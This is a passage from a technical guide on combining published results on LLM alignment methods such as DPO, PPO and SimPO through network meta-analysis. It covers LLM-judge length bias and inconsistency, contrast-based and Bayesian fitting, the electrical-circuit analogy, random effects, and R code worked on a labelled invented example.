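| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

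If a paper tests two methods against the same opponent and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the opponent cancels out of the comparison between them. Papers that use different opponents can then enter the same network.

When two papers each report a single win rate against different opponents, comparing them requires knowing how strong one opponent is relative to the other. Suppose A wins 60% against gpt-4-0314 and B wins 50% against GPT-4 Turbo. On AlpacaEval 2, gpt-4-0314 wins only 35.3% against GPT-4 Turbo, which is −0.61 in log odds. A's 60% is 0.41 in log odds, so A's estimated log odds against GPT-4 Turbo are 0.41 − 0.61 = −0.20. B's are 0, so the model predicts that A beats B only 45% of the time, despite A's higher reported win rate. This calculation works only if all three win rates come from the same prompts, judge and length correction.

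Even then, the result compares two finished models, which may differ in base model and training data. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore not be a node in the network. It would connect nearly every paper that uses AlpacaEval 2, but those connections would bring back the confounding that relative effects are meant to remove.

### Length correction

Language model judges tend to prefer longer responses. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own normal responses when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

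Their correction fits a regression to the judge's preferences:

log odds of winning = (θm − θb) + φ·tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψm − ψb)·γx

The first term is the Bradley-Terry difference between model m and opponent b. The second term depends on ΔL, the difference in length between the two responses, divided by its standard deviation s. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty of prompt x. Setting the second term to zero gives the predicted win rate for responses of equal length. After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

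The correction can erase a large effect. A Mistral model on the leaderboard, trained with DPO and sampled with best-of-16, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for a 2023 version of GPT-4 whose responses were less than half as long. The corrected scores were 30.0% and 30.2%, which reduced the Mistral model's lead in log odds from 1.05 to about zero.

Alignment training can make responses longer. A raw win rate includes whatever a method gains through length, while a corrected rate is meant to exclude that gain. An analyst should choose one of the two before collecting results. If they are mixed, a method could look better in one paper than in another only because the papers reported different versions.

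### How much the judge can change

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept two models' responses to 500 Arena-Hard prompts fixed and varied only the judging. Three identical runs with GPT-4.1 gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, although an average of 21% of prompts switched between win, tie and loss from run to run. Asking for a verdict without reasoning, which also dropped some other instructions, lowered the score by 4.1 points. That is about 0.16 in log odds, nearly as large as SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama-3-Instruct. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by 0.2 points, while replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0.

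A network meta-analysis uses average scores, so changes in a judge's scores that cancel out across prompts do little harm. A shift that affects all methods equally also cancels out. But a judge that favours one method's style over another's can bias the comparison.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between responses from two anonymous models. They ranked nine models by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes, then compared each judge's ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for two larger Claude models and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. These differences show that the judges aren't interchangeable, although agreement with voters doesn't prove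 that a judge is right.

More prompts would not necessarily fix this. Han and Kim checked whether up to 100 verdicts were enough to reliably recover the human result for 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 8 pairs and Luna on 16, because their average preferences were too close to even or favored the model people liked less.

Adding a second judge is also a limited check. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the human result on 22 of the 23 pairs, but both got the same pair wrong, so requiring them to agree did not catch the error. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree left 15 pairs with no conclusion. Mahadik and colleagues found close agreement between two judges on settings of DPO, but this may therefore not extend to other judges or methods.

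### Judges that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A

The Bradley-Terry model puts all models on one scale, so it can't represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cycles on AlpacaEval, using stored responses from 20 models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo each judged every pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged each judge's four probabilities.

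They chose four sets of three models and counted the prompts on which a judge's three preferences were inconsistent. They treated a probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, so an inconsistency could be a full cycle or a case where A beats B and B beats C, but A only ties with C. They then repeated the count without the tie rule, so almost all the remaining inconsistencies were full cycles.

| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, without | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without |
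|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gaps between all three | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Two weaker models close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two stronger models close | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the inconsistencies therefore involve ties, as *TrustJudge* (2025) also found. Some come from the threshold for calling a tie. If A beats B with probability 0.52, B beats C with 0.52 and A beats C with 0.54, the Bradley-Terry model fits all three probabilities, but the rule treats them as two ties and a win, which it counts as an inconsistency.

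Xu and colleagues' second measure does not use the threshold. For each pair, it predicts the judge's probability from the other two comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, then measures how far the actual probability is from the prediction. GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities again deviated most when all three models were close, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's deviated about twice as much.

The order of the responses explains much of this inconsistency. For the three close models, GPT-4 Turbo was inconsistent on 68 prompts, but only one of these was among the 217 prompts where swapping the order never changed its preference. Xu and colleagues also attribute the inconsistency to the judge's reasoning, though for these models the evidence is a single prompt. Asking the judge to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of inconsistent prompts to 153.

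### What happens after averaging

Averaged over all prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among the 20 models contained no cycles, though one cycle appeared when the researchers used a single call with the responses in random order. Rankings still depended on the opponent. When each of the 20 models served as the opponent in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, two of these rankings agreed on the rank of 61% of the models.

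A change of rank can reflect a tiny difference between neighbours in the ranking, so the size of the deviations matters more for a meta-analysis. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that GPT-4 Turbo will also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The difference is 0.19 in log odds, about the same as SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama-3-Instruct.

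Such a deviation can occur even without cyclic preferences, because the model may hold for each prompt but not for the average. Suppose half the prompts are about coding and half about writing. Against O, B wins 90% of the coding prompts and 10% of the writing prompts, while A wins 90% and 30%. B therefore averages 50% and A averages 60%, and applying the model to these averages predicts that A beats B 60% of the time. Applying it to each half separately gives A 50% on coding and 79% on writing, an average of 65%.

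Xu and colleagues' solution was a round-robin tournament, in which every model plays every other and the Bradley-Terry strengths are those that make all the results most likely. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's:

| Ranking method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent, raw | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin, raw | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Fixed opponent, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% |
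| Round robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% |

With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the rise from 82.1% to 86.3% means the tournament ordered four more pairs as human voters did. Length correction helped much more. A tournament also needs 19 comparisons for each model instead of one, although a version that matches models of similar strength gave nearly the same ranking with about five comparisons per new model.

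Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the comparisons that produce most inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking, because the models being compared are so closely matched. This is reassuring for a leaderboard with a wide range of models, but less so for alignment methods, where the close comparisons are often the ones a developer wants to settle.

### Training judges to be more consistent

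In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce cycles by cleaning the data used to train judges. For each prompt, they drew a graph with an arrow from the losing response to the winning one, and arrows both ways if the verdict changed with the order of the responses. They found groups of responses connected by loops, ranked the responses in each group by number of wins, and removed the verdicts that contradicted this ranking. About 80% of the data remained.

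They then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full and the cleaned data. The share of responses in inconsistent loops was 64.3% with the full data and 50.5% with the cleaned data. These figures are far higher than Xu and colleagues', partly because they cover seven responses per prompt instead of three, and one tie can place several responses in a loop. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect, so the improvement depended on which verdicts were removed.

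Agreement with human judgments rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer response would never produce a cycle.

### Cyclic preferences and transitivity between studies

Cyclic (intransitive) preferences are a different problem from a failure of transitivity between studies. Balancing effect modifiers across studies can restore transitivity, but it can't remove cyclic preferences, because they can occur with one dataset, one judge and one set of trained models. Transitivity between studies can also fail without cyclic preferences. Li's maths results involved no judge, yet linking comparisons at different model sizes gave the wrong answer.

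Comparing every method with the same opponent can hide a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 55% of the time. Against C, A scores 45% and B scores 55%, which predicts that B beats A 60% of the time, even though A actually beats B. Scores against one opponent always form a single ranking, so the cycle can be seen only by comparing A with B directly or changing the opponent.

### Choosing a judge for the network

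The simplest policy is to include only results from one judge, with the same version, instructions and length correction. But providers can retire a judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, AlpacaEval 2's original judge. New papers can still use the opponent's stored responses but need another judge, so a network limited to the original judge would soon stop growing.

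Analysts can instead include several judges and treat the judge as an effect modifier. This keeps more studies, but each judge needs enough of them to distinguish its effect from those of other study features. If all the PPO studies used one judge and all the SimPO studies used another, no statistical adjustment could separate the judge's effect from the method's.

Rescoring is better where researchers have released their models' responses, or the models themselves. One judge can then evaluate every study under the same instructions. It can also remove the outside opponent by comparing the methods within each study directly, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend when there is a natural baseline. Lushtaku and colleagues have released open-source software that supports this, and they put the cost of one open judge, Gemma 4 31B, at $0.25 per 1,000 verdicts. Ten studies with five methods each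 have 100 pairs of methods, so judging 805 prompts in both orders for every pair takes 161,000 verdicts and costs about $40.

Lushtaku and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with published leaderboards or across versions of the software, so rescored and published results should not share a network. Rescoring also does not remove differences in base models, training data or tuning. If only some studies' outputs are public, the analyst can rescore those with both the old judge's replacement and a second judge. The analyst can then use any change in the relative effects to decide whether the remaining published results are safe to include in a separate analysis.

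## Fitting the network model

Once every comparison has a log odds ratio and a standard error, a network model finds the consistent set of effects that lies closest to all the results. Averaging the studies of each pair of methods separately usually gives estimates that contradict one another. Suppose these averages show DPO beating SFT by 0.65 in log odds, PPO beating DPO by 0.10, and PPO beating SFT by 0.90. The first two imply that PPO beats SFT by 0.75, not 0.90. Ades and colleagues argue that nobody can pick the best treatment from such unrelated estimates, because the true effects in any one population must add up.

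### One unknown per method

The usual choice is the contrast-based model, which *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) describes as the most popular approach. It uses only differences between arms of the same study. The analyst chooses a reference method, here SFT, and gives every other method one unknown, its effect relative to SFT. Chaimani and colleagues call these the basic comparisons. Four methods form six pairs but have only three basic effects, because every other effect is a difference between two of them:

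d(PPO over DPO) = d(PPO) − d(DPO)

The choice of reference doesn't affect the estimates, and a study without an SFT arm still contributes to them. A study comparing PPO with DPO, for example, helps estimate the difference between their basic effects.

If study i compares method B with method A, the model for its result is

yᵢ = d(B) − d(A) + εᵢ

where εᵢ is a normally distributed error with the study's standard error. For now, every study of the same comparison has the same true effect. Letting true effects vary between studies adds a second error term with standard deviation τ.

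### Five invented studies

The figures in this example are invented. Each study has two arms, and best-of-16 means sampling from the SFT model.

| Study | Comparison | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Weight (1/SE²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO over SFT | 0.80 | 0.15 | 44.4 |
| 2 | DPO over SFT | 0.50 | 0.15 | 44.4 |
| 3 | PPO over SFT | 0.90 | 0.20 | 25.0 |
| 4 | PPO over DPO | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25.0 |
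| 5 | Best-of-16 over SFT | 0.70 | 0.15 | 44.4 |

Weighted least squares chooses the basic effects that minimize the sum of weight × (observed effect − fitted effect)². Write D for DPO's effect over SFT and P for PPO's. Setting the derivative with respect to each to zero gives two equations:

113.89·D − 25·P = 55.28

−25·D + 50·P = 25

The second equation simplifies to P = 0.5 + 0.5·D, which places PPO halfway between the values from its two studies, 0.90 from study 3 and D + 0.10 from study 4. Substituting this into the first equation gives 101.39·D = 67.78, so D = 0.668 and P = 0.834. Best-of-16 appears only in study 5, so its effect is 0.70.

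Larger networks need matrices. Davies and Galla (2022), in *Network Meta-Analysis*, an introduction written for physicists, set out the general form. The results go into a vector y, the basic effects into a vector d, and the comparisons into a design matrix X with one row per result. A row has +1 for the method tested, −1 for its comparator, and 0 elsewhere. The reference has no column. For the five studies:

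```
         DPO   PPO   Bo16
study 1   1     0     0
study 2   1     0     0
study 3   0     1     0
study 4  -1     1     0
study 5   0     0     1
```

With W as the matrix of weights, the estimates and their covariance matrix are

d̂ = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy

Cov(d̂) = (XᵀWX)⁻¹

In the covariance matrix, DPO's effect has a variance of 0.00986, so its standard error is 0.099. PPO's effect has a variance of 0.02247, and the covariance between the two effects is 0.00493. The effect of PPO relative to DPO is 0.834 − 0.668 = 0.166, with variance 0.00986 + 0.02247 − 2 × 0.00493 = 0.02247 and standard error 0.150.

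The estimate for best-of-16 is higher than the estimate for DPO by 0.700 − 0.668 = 0.032. The two estimates share no data, so the variance of their difference is 0.0225 + 0.00986 = 0.0324, and its standard error is 0.180. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.32 to 0.38, so either method could be better.

### The network as an electrical circuit

The matrix formula makes it hard to see how the evidence combines. *Network meta-analysis, electrical networks and graph theory* (Rücker, 2012) introduced a clearer analogy with electrical circuits, in which each method is a junction and each two-arm study is a resistor whose resistance is the study's variance. Studies of the same comparison act like resistors in parallel, so their inverse variances add. Studies that form a chain act like resistors in series, so their variances add.

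Two routes connect DPO and SFT in the example. Studies 1 and 2 sit in parallel, with a combined variance of 0.0225/2 = 0.01125, and their average effect is 0.65. The route through PPO has variance 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and implies an effect of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The network estimate weights each route by 1/variance:

(88.9 × 0.65 + 12.5 × 0.80)/(88.9 + 12.5) = 0.668

The same reasoning works for PPO over DPO. Study 4 gives 0.10 with variance 0.04. The route through SFT gives 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 with variance 0.04 + 0.01125 = 0.05125. Their weighted average is 0.166.

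Observed effects correspond to voltages between junctions in a circuit. Voltages around a closed loop sum to zero, but the three average effects around the SFT, DPO and PPO loop miss zero by 0.15. Least squares finds the nearest set of effects that does sum to zero. It divides the 0.15 in proportion to the variances, so the least precise results change most. Each PPO comparison moves by 0.066, and DPO over SFT moves by 0.018.

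The currents are the coefficients that multiply the study results in the network estimate, so they show how much each study contributes. If one unit of current flows between DPO and SFT, 0.877 flows directly and 0.123 flows through PPO. A negative coefficient means that the study's result enters the estimate with its sign reversed.

| Study | DPO over SFT | PPO over DPO | Best-of-16 over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
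| 1: DPO over SFT | 0.438 | −0.219 | −0.438 |
| 2: DPO over SFT | 0.438 | −0.219 | −0.438 |
| 3: PPO over SFT | 0.123 | 0.438 | −0.123 |
| 4: PPO over DPO | −0.123 | 0.562 | 0.123 |
| 5: Best-of-16 over SFT | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network estimate | 0.668 | 0.166 | 0.032 |

Studies 1 and 2 have most of the weight in the estimate for DPO over SFT. For PPO over DPO, the single direct study has 56% of the weight and the indirect comparison through SFT has 44%. An error of 0.2 in study 1 would move DPO's effect by 0.09, but the same error in study 5 would move every best-of-16 comparison by the full 0.2.

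A computer can also reach the solution without inverting a matrix. *Network meta-analysis and diffusion* (Rücker, Davies and Schwarzer, 2026) proves that a series of steps like those of a random walk on the network gives the same estimates. One version holds SFT at 0, starts every other method at 0, and repeatedly resets each of the others to the weighted average of the values its neighbours imply. In the example, DPO and PPO move to 0.485 and 0.500 on the first pass and 0.595 and 0.743 on the second. By the fifth, they reach 0.666 and 0.830, close to the final 0.668 and 0.834.

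Combining routes reduces the standard error of PPO over DPO from 0.20 to 0.15. The gain can be much larger when direct evidence is weak. Chaimani and colleagues give an example from treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding, where the outcome was patients' dissatisfaction after a year. Direct trials of Mirena, a hormonal coil, against an older group of surgical techniques gave an odds ratio of 2.84, with an interval from 0.51 to 15.87. The network estimate was 0.88, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.84. The direct trials provided almost no information, so the indirect evidence determined the network estimate, which is a benefit only if that evidence is sound.

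### Studies with three or more arms

Each effect from a multi-arm study gets its own row in the design matrix. A study of DPO, PPO and best-of-16 could use DPO as its baseline, which gives two rows:

```
                 DPO   PPO   Bo16
PPO over DPO     -1     1     0
Bo16 over DPO    -1     0     1
```

When two results share an arm, the analyst puts their variances and the resulting covariance in one block of the error matrix V and uses W = V⁻¹. The formula for the estimates stays the same. Chaimani and colleagues warn that ordinary meta-regression, which treats every row as independent, works only if the network has no multi-arm studies.

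The R package netmeta instead uses the circuit to handle multi-arm studies. It replaces each one with a set of imaginary two-arm studies that have the same overall variances. Suppose each pairwise comparison in a three-arm study has variance 0.04. If each of the three replacement studies has variance R, the overall variance between any two arms is R in parallel with 2R, which is 2R/3. Setting this equal to 0.04 gives R = 0.06. Entering all three comparisons with their original variance would give 0.04 in parallel with 0.08, or 0.027, and the study would get 50% too much weight.

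When all pairwise comparisons in a study are equally precise, the correction multiplies each variance by half the number of arms. Pang and colleagues' main experiment has eleven arms, so the correction multiplies the variance of each of its 55 comparisons by 5.5. Together, the 55 then carry the weight of 10 comparisons, which is the number of independent comparisons eleven arms can supply. Without this correction, one large alignment experiment could outweigh dozens of smaller ones.

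### Frequentist and Bayesian fitting

The calculation so far is frequentist. It treats the effects as fixed unknowns and describes how the estimates would vary if the studies were repeated. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data. The result is a posterior distribution, which allows direct statements such as "there is a 57% probability that best-of-16 beats DPO", if one accepts the model and the prior.

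With vague priors and no variation between studies, the two approaches give almost the same numbers. A normal prior centred on zero works like an extra study that found no effect. If its standard deviation is 100, it adds a weight of 0.0001 and leaves best-of-16's effect at 0.700. A standard deviation of 1 adds a weight of 1 and lowers the effect to 0.685.

Frequentist and Bayesian results can differ more in real analyses. In the textbook chapter *Network Meta-Analysis*, Thom, Welton and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to 39 trials of ways to wash out surgical wounds. In both fits, antibiotic solution reduced infections compared with a non-antibacterial one. For antiseptic solution, the frequentist odds ratio was 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.05, and the Bayesian one was 0.58, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.95. An analyst who looked only at whether the interval excluded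 1 would have concluded that antiseptic solution had an effect from the Bayesian fit but not from the frequentist one.

Thom and colleagues attribute the differences to the estimation procedures, the priors, and the frequentist software's practice of adding 0.5 to the counts of studies in which an arm had no events. The same issue can arise in alignment when a model gives no harmful responses on a safety test. The log odds are then infinite, so the frequentist calculation needs an adjustment of this kind, whereas a Bayesian model can use the counts as they are. The adjustment matters little for a win rate of 30% on 805 prompts.

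Karahalios, White and colleagues (2025) refitted 118 medical networks in *An investigation of the impact of using contrast- and arm-synthesis models*, the largest comparison of this kind. Two Bayesian contrast-based models with different priors for τ agreed well. The frequentist version tended to show less benefit, with odds ratios averaging 0.57 times those of the Bayesian model with a vague prior. That average is hard to reconcile with their plot of individual differences, where the limits of agreement were only −0.2 to 0.2 on what appears to be the log scale. The direction of the difference is therefore better established than its size.

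Frequentist fitting is fast, needs no priors and is easy to reproduce, so it is a sensible first analysis. Bayesian fitting is more useful when a network has too few studies to estimate τ or when the results will be used in a cost calculation. Ades and colleagues stress that such a calculation must account for the joint uncertainty of all the effects. Frequentists can do this too, by simulating from the estimates and their covariance matrix.

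### When papers report scores instead of differences

Alignment papers nearly always report a score for each arm, so one option is to model the scores themselves. Medical statisticians have argued for years about whether to do this, partly because they use "arm-based" in two senses. Hawkins, Scott and Woods (2015), in *‘Arm‐based’ parameterization for network meta‐analysis*, used it for a data layout with one row per arm, which makes multi-arm studies easy to enter. On a set of trials about quitting smoking, their results were comparable with those of a contrast-based analysis.

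Models that pool absolute outcomes across studies are more controversial, and Dias and Ades (2015), in *Absolute or relative effects?*, called them a radical departure from current practice. White, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of arm‐based and contrast‐based models for network meta‐analysis*, traced the main difference between the two types of model to the study intercept, the baseline level of each study. If each study's intercept is estimated freely, only differences within studies affect the results, even when the data are arm-level scores. Differences between studies affect the results too if the intercepts come from a common distribution.

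The indirect comparison of SimPO (on Llama-3-Base) with DPO (on Llama-3-Instruct), based on Meng and colleagues' scores, shows the consequence. In log odds, SimPO's score is 0.873 below DPO's, and the SFT score in SimPO's setting is 1.671 below the one in DPO's. The models estimate SimPO's effect over DPO as

−0.873 + k × 1.671

where k is the share of the gap in SFT scores that the model removes. A contrast-based model has k = 1 and gives 0.80, the same as the simple subtraction of effects. Comparing the raw scores means k = 0 and gives −0.87.

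With random intercepts, k = s²/(s² + e), where s² is the variance of true SFT scores between studies and e is the sampling variance of one SFT score. If s² is 1 and e is 0.014, roughly the average for these two scores, k is 0.986 and the estimate is 0.78. The bias is tiny because each SFT score is measured precisely, using 805 prompts. This fits Senn's view, cited by White and colleagues, that random intercepts probably do little harm in practice.

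The arm-based model that started the dispute, by Hong and colleagues, goes further and lets a method's effect depend on the study's baseline. If true scores vary equally in every arm and sampling error is negligible, k equals ρ, the correlation between arms' true log odds across studies. The result then depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | SimPO over DPO |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 | 0.21 |
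| 0.5 | −0.04 |

The direct effects were 0.18 and 0.24, so a ρ of about 0.65 would have given nearly the right answer. This is the best argument for an arm-based model in alignment. DPO's gain over SFT was larger where the SFT score was lower, and a model that allows for this can correct some of the error in an indirect comparison. But two studies are too few to estimate ρ, and a modest error in it can reverse the ranking. A correlation estimated from a varied set of papers would also mix the effects of base model, data and judge.

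Arm-based models can also be fragile. In Karahalios and colleagues' study, the version that lets variance differ between treatments failed to converge for 25 of the 118 networks. Where both arm-based versions worked, the unequal-variance version gave odds ratios that were on average 0.68 times those of the equal-variance version. White and colleagues accept both families of model but want a strong reason to use random intercepts.

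Another advantage of arm-based models is that they predict absolute outcomes. *Bayesian network meta-analysis methods for combining individual participant data and aggregate data* (2022) used one on arthritis trials to estimate response rates of 29% on placebo and 58% on the drug tocilizumab. A developer can also predict an absolute score without an arm-based model, by adding a relative effect to the log odds of their own baseline. If the developer's SFT model scores 20%, its log odds are −1.386. Adding DPO's effect of 0.668 gives −0.718, or a predicted score of 33%. The developer's own baseline is also more relevant than an average over published models, an argument that Dias and Ades made about patients.

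The contrast-based model should therefore be the main analysis for alignment networks. Entering differences between methods instead of scores also lets the analyst supply paired standard errors and include variation between training runs, whereas software that reads arm-level counts normally treats the arms as independent samples.

### Software

For frequentist fitting, the main R package is netmeta, which Rücker and colleagues used for their 2026 paper. Each row of its input table is one comparison, and a positive effect means that `treat1` did better than `treat2` if the outcome is a success. This code fits the invented example:

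```r
library(netmeta)

d <- data.frame(
  study  = c("1", "2", "3", "4", "5"),
  treat1 = c("DPO", "DPO", "PPO", "PPO", "Bo16"),
  treat2 = c("SFT", "SFT", "SFT", "DPO", "SFT"),
  TE     = c(0.80, 0.50, 0.90, 0.10, 0.70),
  seTE   = c(0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15))

netconnection(treat1, treat2, study, data = d)

fit <- netmeta(TE, seTE, treat1, treat2, study, data = d,
               sm = "OR", common = TRUE, random = FALSE,
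               reference.group = "SFT")

fit$TE.common["PPO", "DPO"]     # 0.166
fit$seTE.common["PPO", "DPO"]   # 0.150
```

A three-arm study needs three rows with the same study label, one for each pair of arms, so that the package can apply its correction for multi-arm studies. If the data are counts, `pairwise()` calculates the log odds ratios and their standard errors.

For Bayesian fitting, Thom and colleagues use multinma, which runs on the statistical engine Stan. Its simplest input is a table with one row per arm, here called `arms`, giving the number of correct answers and the number of problems:

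```r
library(multinma)

net <- set_agd_arm(arms, study = study, trt = method,
                   r = correct, n = total, trt_ref = "SFT")

fit_b <- nma(net, trt_effects = "fixed",
             prior_intercept = normal(scale = 100),
             prior_trt = normal(scale = 100))
```

This model is contrast-based even though its input is arm-level, because the very wide prior on the intercepts lets each study have its own baseline. The package also accepts differences between arms, through `set_agd_contrast()`. The model's output includes Rhat, which compares several runs of the simulation. Thom and colleagues treat values below 1.05 as acceptable. Other R packages include gemtc for Bayesian contrast-based models and pcnetmeta for arm-based ones.

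### Gaps and single threads

Suppose study 5 had compared best-of-16 with best-of-4 instead of with SFT, leaving the network disconnected. The model could still estimate the difference between those two, but adding the same number to both effects would not change the fit. The matrix XᵀWX would then have no inverse, and no wire would join the two parts of the circuit. More studies within either part would not connect them.

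The analyst can report the two parts separately or look for a study that connects them. One comparison of best-of-16 with DPO would connect every method in one part to every method in the other. Merging nodes, for example by treating best-of-16 and best-of-32 as one method, can also connect the parts, but this assumes that the merged versions work equally well. An arm-based model with random intercepts will produce an estimate even if the parts remain unconnected, but with no shared arm to adjust for the baseline, that estimate relies entirely on comparing scores across papers.

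When only one study connects a method to the network, the model has no other evidence to check that study's result against. In the example, the estimated effect of best-of-16 is exactly the result of study 5, so the model fits that study perfectly whether or not its result is right. If the researchers ran best-of-16 with an unusually good reward model, the resulting advantage carries over in full to the comparisons with DPO and PPO.

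More studies of DPO against SFT, however many, could reduce the standard error of best-of-16 over DPO only from 0.180 to 0.150, because study 5, the only study of best-of-16 against SFT, contributes 0.150 by itself. A second study of best-of-16 against SFT, with the same precision as study 5, would reduce the standard error to 0.145.

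## Modelling differences between studies

In the model so far, all studies of the same comparison share one true effect, so their results can differ only through sampling error. That is unrealistic for alignment studies, because a change in model size or hyperparameters can reverse the sign of an effect. Analysts can either allow for this variation, which widens the intervals, or try to explain it, which requires more data.

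### The random-effects model

A random-effects model adds one term to the equation for each study. If study i compares method B with method A, its result is

yᵢ = d(B) − d(A) + uᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is sampling error, as before, and uᵢ is the gap between this study's true effect and the average one. The uᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Each result now has a weight of 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²).

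In the invented example, only DPO over SFT has two studies, with effects of 0.80 and 0.50. With two studies, the common estimators of τ² all equal half the amount by which the squared difference exceeds the sum of the sampling variances:

τ² = [(0.80 − 0.50)² − (0.15² + 0.15²)]/2 = 0.0225

This gives τ = 0.15. (If the result is negative, the estimate is zero.) Using this value for the whole network has the following effect:

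| Comparison | Estimate (SE), τ = 0 | Estimate (SE), τ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 0.668 (0.099) | 0.673 (0.138) |
| PPO over SFT | 0.834 (0.150) | 0.836 (0.190) |
| PPO over DPO | 0.166 (0.150) | 0.164 (0.190) |
| Best-of-16 over SFT | 0.700 (0.150) | 0.700 (0.212) |
| Best-of-16 over DPO | 0.032 (0.180) | 0.027 (0.253) |

The estimates hardly move, but the standard errors grow by 27% to 41%. The 95% confidence interval for best-of-16 over DPO now runs from −0.47 to 0.52. In netmeta, the analyst can set τ by hand:

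```r
fit_re <- netmeta(TE, seTE, treat1, treat2, study, data = d,
                  sm = "OR", common = FALSE, random = TRUE,
                  tau.preset = 0.15, reference.group = "SFT")

fit_re$TE.random["Bo16", "DPO"]     # 0.027
fit_re$seTE.random["Bo16", "DPO"]   # 0.253
```

### One τ or several

Best-of-16 has only one study, so the data can't show how much its effect varies between studies. The calculation used the value of 0.15 from the DPO studies, which assumes that τ is the same for every comparison. *Assessing the Impact of Model Assumptions in Network Meta-Regression* (Kwarteng, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as the convention. It also determines the covariance between effects in multi-arm studies. Two effects measured against the same baseline must have a covariance of τ²/2, so that the variance of their difference is τ² + τ² − 2 × τ²/2 = τ².

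Assuming the same τ for every comparison looks doubtful for alignment methods. In Meng and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results, DPO's effect over SFT differed by 0.56 between the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3, while SimPO's effect over DPO differed by only 0.06. A single τ would probably be too small for the first comparison and too large for the second.

Thorlund, Thabane and Mills (2013), in *Modelling heterogeneity variances in multiple treatment comparison meta-analysis*, compared the common τ with several alternatives on two medical datasets. One alternative gives each comparison its own τ, which is flexible, but the estimate is very imprecise when a comparison has few studies. Another assumes these values come from a shared distribution, so each estimate also uses some information from the other comparisons.

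Analysts can also require the τ values for different comparisons to be compatible with one another. If τ is a for DPO versus SFT and b for PPO versus SFT, and the two effects have correlation ρ across studies, then τ for PPO versus DPO is √(a² + b² − 2ρab), which must lie between |a − b| and a + b. For example, if a = 0.15 and b = 0.10, it lies between 0.05 and 0.25.

Thorlund and colleagues found that a common τ gave precise but poor estimates of the variation. It also produced treatment rankings that differed considerably from those of the alternatives, which were largely similar to each other. These results come from two datasets, too few to establish a general rule. An alignment analyst with enough studies could try a compromise, with one τ for comparisons with SFT and another for comparisons between variants of preference optimization.

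### Q and I²

Cochran's Q measures how far the results lie from the fitted values of the model without random effects. It is the sum of weight × (observed effect − fitted effect)², the quantity that least squares minimizes. If the studies differ only by chance, Q should be close to its degrees of freedom, which for two-arm studies are the number of studies minus the number of basic effects.

I² is the share of Q beyond what chance would produce:

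I² = (Q − df)/Q, or zero if this is negative

For the two DPO studies, Q is 0.30²/0.045 = 2.0 with one degree of freedom, so I² is 50%, and the p-value of 0.16 is not significant. Thom and colleagues give the version of this calculation for a network. Here, the five studies and three basic effects leave two degrees of freedom, Q is 2.25, and I² falls to 11%. The three comparisons between SFT, DPO and PPO agree closely, adding only 0.25 to Q, compared with an average of 1 expected from chance alone.

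Estimating τ from the whole network's Q therefore gives only 0.06, which is the value netmeta returns without `tau.preset`. With this τ, the standard error of the estimate for best-of-16 over DPO would be 0.19 instead of 0.25. Both values of τ are reasonable estimates from the same five results.

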